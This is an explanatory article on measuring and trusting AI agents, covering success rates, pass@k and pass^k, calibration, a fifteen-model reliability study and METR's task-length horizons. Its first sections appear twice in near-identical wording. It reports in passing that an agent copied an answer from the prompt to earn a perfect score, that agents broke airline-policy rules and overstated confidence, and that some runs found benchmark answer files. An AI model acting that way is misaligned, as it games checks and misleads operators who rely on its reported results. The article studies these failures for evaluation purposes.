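# When to Trust an AI Agent: How Reliability Varies with Task, Codebase and Prompt, and How Much to Delegate

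## What reliability and trust mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and search the web. An agent can succeed at a job in one setting and fail at a similar-looking job in another, and it can fail when it repeats a job it has just done well. Anyone who hands work to an agent has to judge how far to trust it and how much weight to give its record in other settings.

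A small firm's billing program sometimes charges a customer twice. A programmer gives an agent access to the firm's repository (its code, with the history of changes), pastes in a complaint and asks for a fix. The model by itself only produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that turns parts of that text into commands, runs them, returns the output to the model and limits which files the model can change. The firm is the operator, the party that sets the task and the permissions and bears the result. Each attempt, from request to finished patch, is a run, and the record of its steps is the trajectory. If the firm swaps the harness, it has, for practical purposes, a different agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise says that testing "an agent" means testing the model and harness together.

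A success test determines whether a run counts as successful. For a bug fix, the usual test is that the program's failing checks now pass and the others still do. The agent's closing message isn't evidence either way. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. Success tests can pass bad runs and fail good ones. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) with simulated shop and airline customers, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the final database with the correct one. They acknowledge that an agent can pass after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

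The success rate is the share of runs that meet the success test. If the agent fixes the billing bug in 7 runs out of 10, its success rate on that bug is 70%.

### One success rate or many

On one view, the firm can look up the model's success rate, P(success | model), which reads "the probability of success, given the model", and trust models with higher rates more. On the other view, the firm needs P(success | model, harness, task, codebase, prompt), and a rate measured on somebody else's tasks and code is at best a hint.

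Simple arithmetic connects the two. Call any combination of harness, task, codebase and prompt a setting, s. Then

P(success | model) = Σ P(s) × P(success | model, s)

where the sum runs over all settings and P(s) is the share of each one in the testers' collection. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs at one task and 50% at another. A benchmark with equal numbers of runs at each gives 70%, a rate that holds for neither task. An operator whose work is nine-tenths the harder task will see 54%. Nobody disputes the formula. The dispute is over how far the terms inside the sum differ from one another, and whether an operator can find out what they are.

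The model-level figure is useful because every operator can use the results of one set of runs, and because models that face the same tasks can be compared. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the UK government, most often reports average pass rates. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* calls them useful for understanding what agents can do, but warns that on their own they can flatten important nuances. The figure is also at least weakly predictive, since an operator who knows only that one model scored 80% and another 20% on the same varied tasks should expect the first to do better.

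There is a statistical argument on this side too, and it seems to me the stronger one is the shortage of data.

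## What reliability and trust mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and search the web. An agent can succeed at a job in one setting and fail at a similar-looking job in another, and it can fail when it repeats a job it has just done well. Anyone who hands work to an agent has to judge how far to trust it and how much its record elsewhere should count.

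Suppose a small firm's billing program sometimes charges a customer twice. A programmer gives an agent access to the firm's repository (its code, with the history of changes), pastes in a complaint and asks for a fix. The model itself only produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It turns parts of that text into commands, runs them, returns the output to the model and limits which files the model can change. If the firm swaps the harness, it has, for practical purposes, a different agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise says that testing "an agent" means testing the model and harness together. The firm is the operator, which sets the task and the permissions and bears the consequences. Each attempt, from request to finished patch, is a run, and the record of its steps is the trajectory.

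An agent's run is judged by a success test. For a bug fix, the test is usually that the program's failing checks now pass and the others still do. The agent's closing message is not enough to show success. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. Success tests can also pass bad runs and fail good ones. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) with simulated shop and airline customers, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the final database with the correct one. They acknowledge that an agent can pass after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

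The success rate is the share of runs that meet the success test. If the agent fixes the billing bug in 7 runs out of 10, its success rate on that bug is 70%.

### One success rate or many

One view is that each model has a success rate, P(success | model), meaning the probability of success given the model. The firm can look up this rate, and a model with a higher rate deserves more trust. The other view is that the firm needs P(success | model, harness, task, codebase, prompt), and that a success rate measured on someone else's tasks and code is at best a hint.

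Simple arithmetic connects the two. Call any combination of harness, task, codebase and prompt a setting, s. Then

P(success | model) = Σ P(s) × P(success | model, s)

where the sum runs over all settings and P(s) is the share of each one in the testers' collection. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs at one task and 50% at another. A benchmark with equal numbers of runs at each gives 70%, a rate that holds for neither task. An operator whose work is nine-tenths the harder task will see 54%. Nobody disputes the formula. The dispute is over how far the terms inside the sum differ from one another, and whether an operator can find out what they are.

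Every operator can use a model-level figure from a single set of runs, and the results are comparable because each model faces the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute most often reports average pass rates. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* calls them useful for understanding what agents can do, but warns that on their own they can flatten important nuances. The figure also has some predictive value, since an operator who knows only that one model scored 80% and another 20% on the same varied tasks should expect the first to do better.

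The better argument for this view is that conditional figures need runs in each setting, and runs are scarce. Ten runs at a task with a true success rate of 50% give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so an estimate anywhere from 20% to 80% would be unsurprising. The firm also needs its billing bug fixed only once, so a success rate learned from ten runs at that bug would come too late to inform its decision. In practice, an operator has to pool results from settings that seem alike, and the disagreement between the two views becomes one about which settings are alike enough.

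A programmer deciding whether to give an agent a particular bug, in a particular repository, with particular instructions, needs to know how often the agent succeeds under those conditions. A ranking of models doesn't provide that. Suppose two agents both have an overall success rate of 80%. Agent A always fixes eight out of ten kinds of bug and never fixes the other two, while agent B fixes every kind 80% of the time. An operator who knows A's pattern can leave those two kinds to human programmers and give A the rest with little checking, but somebody has to check every run of B. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

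### Trusting an agent to do what?

Everyday trust depends on the task. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that when a pollster asks a sensible person whether she trusts elementary school teachers, she will answer "To do what?" O'Neill might trust a teacher she knows to teach the youngest class to read, but never to drive the school minibus. Russell Hardin wrote in 2002 that "trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*). In Annette Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued item C.

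In the billing example, A is the firm, B is the model in its harness and X is the repair. Baier's variant also includes what the firm entrusts to the agent. The firm needs more trust to give the agent the code and the live customer database than to give it only a copy of the code, even though the repair is the same.

O'Neill also thinks we should want more trust in the trustworthy, and that "more trust" in general is a foolish aim. She would judge trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matter. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter, because they forget.

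Karen Jones objects that the three-place analysis leaves out a basic kind of trust, "basal trust", which terror often undermines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*. She may well be right about people, but an operator with a bug to assign already has a particular X in mind. More awkwardly, many philosophers separate trust from mere reliance, since a friend can betray someone but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint. In that usage, the firm relies on its agent but does not trust it. O'Neill's question applies equally to reliance, so the choice of word makes little difference to the operator. The same debate includes a remark that does apply to agents, that past some point a person who monitors and constrains another trusts them less. A firm that reads every line of a patch before accepting it needs very little trust in the agent that wrote it.

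### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Engineers had an account of trust before language-model agents existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, meaning a machine or a person, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

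Misuse means relying on automation for more than it can do. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See attribute both partly to a mismatch between trust and capability, and they give three tests for that mismatch.

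Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. If the programmer expects the agent to fix nine billing bugs in ten and it fixes five, she overtrusts it. If she expects it to fix only two, she distrusts it and will probably do work by hand that she could have given to the agent.

Resolution is how much people's trust changes with an agent's capability. If a firm replaces an agent that completes 50% of its jobs with one that completes 95%, and the staff trust the new agent hardly more than the old one, their trust has poor resolution.

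Lee and See distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. Trust has functional specificity when it follows the particular function or mode of the machine, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at one task and 50% at another, an operator who expects 70% at both is right on average but has no functional specificity. An operator whose trust doesn't change when a supplier changes the model inside the harness, or when the work moves to an unfamiliar codebase, lacks temporal specificity.

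The two views of an agent's success rate differ on how much specificity is worth the effort. General trust can be reasonable. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing how able any one engineer is. A model-level score could support similar trust if it guaranteed some minimum across jobs, but an average doesn't. Agent A, for example, has an 80% success rate overall but never fixes bugs of two particular kinds.

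### Repeated runs and stated confidence

Two measures describe what happens when an operator runs the same task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time. Both measures can be estimated from n runs of a task, of which c succeed:

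pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task with 7 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Testers then average the results over tasks.

The right measure depends on whether anyone can recognise a good result. If the firm has a dependable check for double charging, it can run the agent three times and keep a patch that passes, so pass@3 is the relevant measure. Without such a check, a correct patch among the three is of little use because nobody knows which one it is.

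A common shortcut for estimating the chance of k successes in a row is to raise the success rate to the power k. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a 75% success rate per run, which makes the chance of three successes in a row 0.75³, or about 42%. This is correct for a single task with independent runs, but wrong for a success rate averaged over different tasks, as the two imaginary agents show.

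| | Success rate | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always fixes 8 kinds of bug in 10, never the rest) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B (fixes every kind 80% of the time) | 80% | 99% | 51% | 11% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that whenever runs share some hidden condition that shifts their success rate, pass^k is at least as high as the shortcut predicts. The paper recommends treating a large gap as a warning that the runs are not independent draws at one rate. In 2024, Yao and colleagues' best agent, built on the long-superseded GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of runs at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The agent's success rate must therefore have varied a great deal from task to task, even though the model, the harness and the shop's rules stayed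 the same.

Published results often do not allow this kind of calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only pass@1, the plain success rate, and too often from a single run. The choice of pass mark can also affect how models rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that gives each run a graded score, sets its pass mark at 0.75. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 leaves the ranking of models by pass^3 nearly unchanged, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.89 (1 means the same order), but at 0.90 the correlation drops to 0.74.

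An agent can also report its confidence in each run. Statistical calibration is how closely that confidence matches the observed success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred runs is well calibrated if 80 succeed, and overconfident by 25 points if only 55 do. Lee and See use "calibration" to describe the operator's trust rather than the agent's estimates, but an operator who accepts an overconfident agent's estimates will be miscalibrated in their sense too.

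Calibration alone does not help anyone choose which runs to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every run and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell good runs from bad. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates the two. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing gives 0.5. If two failed runs have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three successful runs have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The failed run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

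### Capability, reliability and severity

Capability is what an agent can do, and reliability is how dependably it does it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability as the average success rate and reliability as the share of tasks that succeed on every repeated run. Under that definition, reliability can never exceed capability. Rabanser and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how predictably it fails. Under theirs, a weak agent can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work. O'Neill's forgetful friends, by contrast, are capable but unreliable.

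Severity is how much harm a failure does, and neither capability nor reliability determines it. Suppose one agent fails in 20% of runs, each time producing a bad patch that costs $50 of a programmer's time, and another fails in 1% of runs, each time corrupting customer records at a cost of $50,000. Failures cost the firm an average of $10 per run with the first agent and $500 per run with the second, even though the second fails much less often.

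## How often the same agent repeats its own success

Two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds in 60% of its runs. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and never the other four, so its pass^5 is 60%. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Outcome consistency expresses the same difference on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the average over tasks of

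(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

In practice testers have to estimate p from a handful of runs, and this makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. Five runs of a task with a 60% success rate all end the same way about 9% of the time, by luck, and the task then contributes 1. With K runs, the expected contribution of a task is

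(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

With five runs per task, the erratic agent would therefore score about 0.23 on average, not 0.04. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20, so a five-run score of 0.2 is close to the bottom of the scale.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They group the measures into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness is whether it keeps working when the wording, data formats or tools change a little. Predictability is whether people can tell from its stated confidence when it will fail. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules of its job, and how badly.

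Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of requests to expect or which conditions to assume. They offer their measures as a working substitute.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. Each agent ran each task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of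 each task, injected tool faults such as timeouts, or changed the format of dates, field names and tool outputs. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectory for broken rules.

The table's last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard. Each score is an average across the two benchmarks, and higher is better throughout.

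| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average divergence (Jensen–Shannon) between two runs' action frequencies | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between two runs' action sequences, as a share of the longer one | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
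| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats and interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, within bands of similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
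| | Brier | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of cases with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | 0.39–0.88 |

The Brier measure combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79. If it stated 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

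### What the fifteen agents scored

Over two years, agents' accuracy improved a lot but their reliability improved only a little. On Princeton's dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from how reliability is scored. Two of the three robustness measures were already near 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise, and outcome consistency gives full credit to an agent that fails a task every time. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

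Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of it. It can't fall below (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's average success rate. That minimum is 0.44 for the agent at 16.7% and zero for an agent at 50%, so it's fairer to compare agents of similar accuracy. Three agents on the dashboard succeed in 50% to 53% of runs, but their outcome consistency is 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how consistent an agent is.

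Older figures for this measure aren't comparable with those in the final version. The preprint's formula wrongly gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so in effect it reported the share of tasks on which they did. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%, calculated that way. The final version also removed three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers: an answer file stored beside the task, file paths that named the benchmark, and copies of the answers online. It added a missing software component whose absence had made every task with an Excel file fail. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises consistency, because every run fails in the same way.

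A model's consistency can vary with the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks, where it succeeds 79.5% of the time, and 0.61 on GAIA, where it succeeds 62.8% of the time. The two benchmarks use different harnesses, so the gap isn't due only to the tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. This is better evidence for the headline finding than the overall trend is, because it compares successive models on one benchmark.

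Agents tend to use the same tools from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Consistency rose steadily with task difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others, although the researchers had expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on hard tasks, and most models' costs became less predictable on those tasks.

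Most agents score near 1 for tolerating faults, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents recover well from technical failures, but the test may have been mild. In their published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls trigger a fault. The test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned a fault to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they made to the environment cover a small part of what agents meet in use and don't include, for example, a new database layout.

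Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. The agent with the lowest prompt score, 0.76, lost about a quarter of its successes when the instructions changed in style but not in meaning. On the airline tasks most recent models lost little, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows no loss for that model. On GAIA several models dropped sharply, probably because a slightly different reading of a research question can start a different web search, while a reworded airline request still leads to the same few valid tool calls. The rewordings imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments, and didn't always match the originals in difficulty. For example, one original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewording simply names Paris.

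Newer models are much better calibrated, but not much better at identifying their own failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On GAIA, models got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which questions they would get wrong, and some of the newest models got worse at discrimination, or telling their successes from their failures. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA. On the airline tasks, discrimination generally improved, though almost every model remained overconfident.

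Newer models also broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the judge, GPT-4o, checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and customers talking the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of cases, and its harm score of 0.40 puts the average violation between medium and high severity. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, where lower scores mean more severe violations and ten of the 15 agents score 0.50 or less. Both severity descriptions rely on GPT-4o's judgements, which Rabanser and colleagues leave to future work to check against human raters.

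### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever they could, but runs still differed.

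They attribute the remaining variation partly to arithmetic, citing work by He and Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A provider's server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the sums. So can the order in which parallel processors finish their work. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. A chatbot may then use a different adjective, while an agent may open a different file first, which can change everything it reads and does afterwards.

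Several of the newest models in the study are reasoning models, whose providers don't let users set the temperature. Some of the variation between their runs therefore comes from random sampling, and we can't tell from the study how much would remain without it.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* examines why an agent fails to repeat its own success by removing possible causes one at a time: randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. It tests agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. GPT-5 running in the Agent S3 harness solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10), so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 42% of them.

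Randomness explained only part of the variation between runs. Three smaller models were run at temperature zero, with software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Their pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. For all three, pass^3 remained below the success rate, so some tasks still succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Making each agent follow one fixed plan on every run brought little further gain. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

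To test the effect of ambiguity, the experimenters rewrote the instructions to state what the success test required. In a separate condition, they kept the original wording, but a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries. To test the effect of changes of plan, they started from the clarified instructions and gave the agent a plan based on its earlier successes and failures. They revised this plan once. Each cell below gives the success rate, then pass^3.

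| Model | Original | Clarified | Clarified, with plan | Original, with feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three models, but mostly because the agents succeeded more often overall. For GPT-5, the gap between success rate and pass^3 shrank only from 12.2 points to 10.5, and for Kimi it grew. Plans affected the gap more, narrowing it to 7.4 points for GPT-5, though they slightly hurt Claude. The experimenters suspect that Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code caused changes that their feedback system did not detect.

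Explaining a failure helped more than extra attempts alone. GPT-5's pass^3 reached 55.7% when the simulated user said only that a run had failed, and 63.2% when the user also gave an explanation. Operators shouldn't expect gains this large, because the experimenters wrote the clarifications from the benchmark's scoring code and used the true results to sort good runs from bad when drawing up plans. An operator with that information would already have a dependable way to check the agent's work.

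### How many recorded passes hold up

Most operators see the result of only one run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examine whether a pass recorded on a benchmark can be trusted, and they include models newer than any in the Princeton study. They mainly use Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance, which scores each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure.

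Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five repeats of 87 of these tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could have recorded a success on 12 tasks that it sometimes failed. The instability was concentrated in a few tasks, and the median task's score hardly changed between runs. Across all the tasks, nearly a quarter of the variation in recorded scores came from which run the benchmark saved.

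Five runs per task are also too few to establish whether an agent's result is stable. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 through a second campaign, with the same configuration, on 50 of the 87 tasks. In the first campaign, 25.3% of tasks had moved between score bands. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks should have varied in the second campaign, but 23 (46.0%) did. They conclude that a verdict from five runs is itself a sample. A gap this wide may also mean that something in the model service or the task environment changed between campaigns, but the data can't confirm this. The campaigns differed only on tasks with a recorded partial success or failure. Of the 15 tasks recorded as passes, five varied in each campaign.

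Across five models on those 50 tasks, the share of tasks whose results varied ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet. When a task with a recorded pass varied, its repeats scored lower on average than the recorded run, partly because a pass leaves almost no room for a higher score. Even so, an operator who tries an agent once, likes the result and adopts it has probably seen one of its better runs.

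Newer models were similarly inconsistent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Five agents had 180 recorded passes, and in 68 of those cases the agent failed the same task in at least one of five runs. This happened with 13 of Claude Opus 5.5's 47 passes and 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43. The runs came from a public leaderboard where entrants choose their own harness and settings, so the difference between the two models may come from those choices rather than the models themselves.

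Sediqin and colleagues use four checks, one of which is repeating the task. They also rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output, look in the trajectory for the work behind the answer, and compare the agent's closing claim with the outcome. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect recorded score, which the grader confirmed, but the agent had copied from the prompt an answer it was supposed to compute. Its five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

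Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam cleared all four checks, and 76 of 180 did on Terminal-Bench. The checks can reject legitimate passes, since ten of the 84 failed automatically because nobody could run their graders offline, and an answer without visible working isn't proof of cheating. Used alone, the re-grading and repetition checks, which don't rely on a model's judgement of the run, leave 34 of the 84 passes and 90 of the 180. The repetition check is too lenient in one respect. It requires only that the five repeats agree with one another, so the 19 trusted passes include one from a Gemini model that failed all five repeats.

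### Capability by another name

Reliability needs separate study because accuracy doesn't distinguish predictable failures, which developers can find and fix, from random ones. The exception is an agent that always succeeds, which is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this exception but call it practically vacuous, since current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

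How much the objection matters depends on the success rate. If runs are independent, an agent that averages 60% can have a pass^5 from 8% to 60%. The range is 33% to 80% for an agent that averages 80%, 59% to 90% at 90%, and 95% to 99% at 99%. Measuring repeated success would therefore add little for agents near 99%, but the agents in these studies are mostly at 80% or below. Even at 99%, the success rate wouldn't show whether the remaining failures were harmless.

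Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unattended, high-stakes work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% for reliability not to be an issue, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach them. They also admit that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their preprint's data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They distrust that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, which is a reasonable guess that their data don't test.

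Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it returned the same ideas every day. An agent that can reach its goal by several routes may also cope better when one is blocked, and training for consistency could discourage models from exploring, which is how they find new solutions. Rabanser and colleagues reply in their appendix that users can weight the measures differently or leave some out. An operator who must audit each step will want the agent to take the same sequence of actions every time, but the sequence doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the finished patch.

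This reply works well for the path an agent takes but is less complete for outcomes, because inconsistent success can also be useful when the operator can reliably check the results. With up to five attempts per task, the erratic agent from the start of this section solves 99% of the tasks, while the steady agent still solves 60%.

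## How success depends on the task

Agents fail big jobs more often than small ones, and a job's size can be roughly measured by how long a skilled person would take to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, used this measure to rate agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent's own working time doesn't count, and agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

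An agent's chance of success depends on more than the length of the task, so an operator can't work it out just by estimating how long the job would take a person and looking up the model's time horizon.

### From task length to success rate

METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic success test. For most of them, METR paid professionals to attempt the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. For 29% it had no valid times and used an expert's value instead. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

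P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each halving of the task's length adds the slope, s, to the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original collection and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A 50% success rate means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings, so s = ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.41, and each halving of the task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which requires halving the 289-minute task 7.3 times, to about 2 minutes.

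The table extends this calculation to other success rates. Its last column uses a rival model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which starts from the same 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

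The figures for 90% and above are extrapolations and are too unreliable to plan work around. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% of them, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

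The 50% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% figure has further problems. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and make an agent appear worse on short ones. Until March 2026, a mistake in the curve-fitting software also made every curve too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons (METR, 2026). The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 dates from before the correction.

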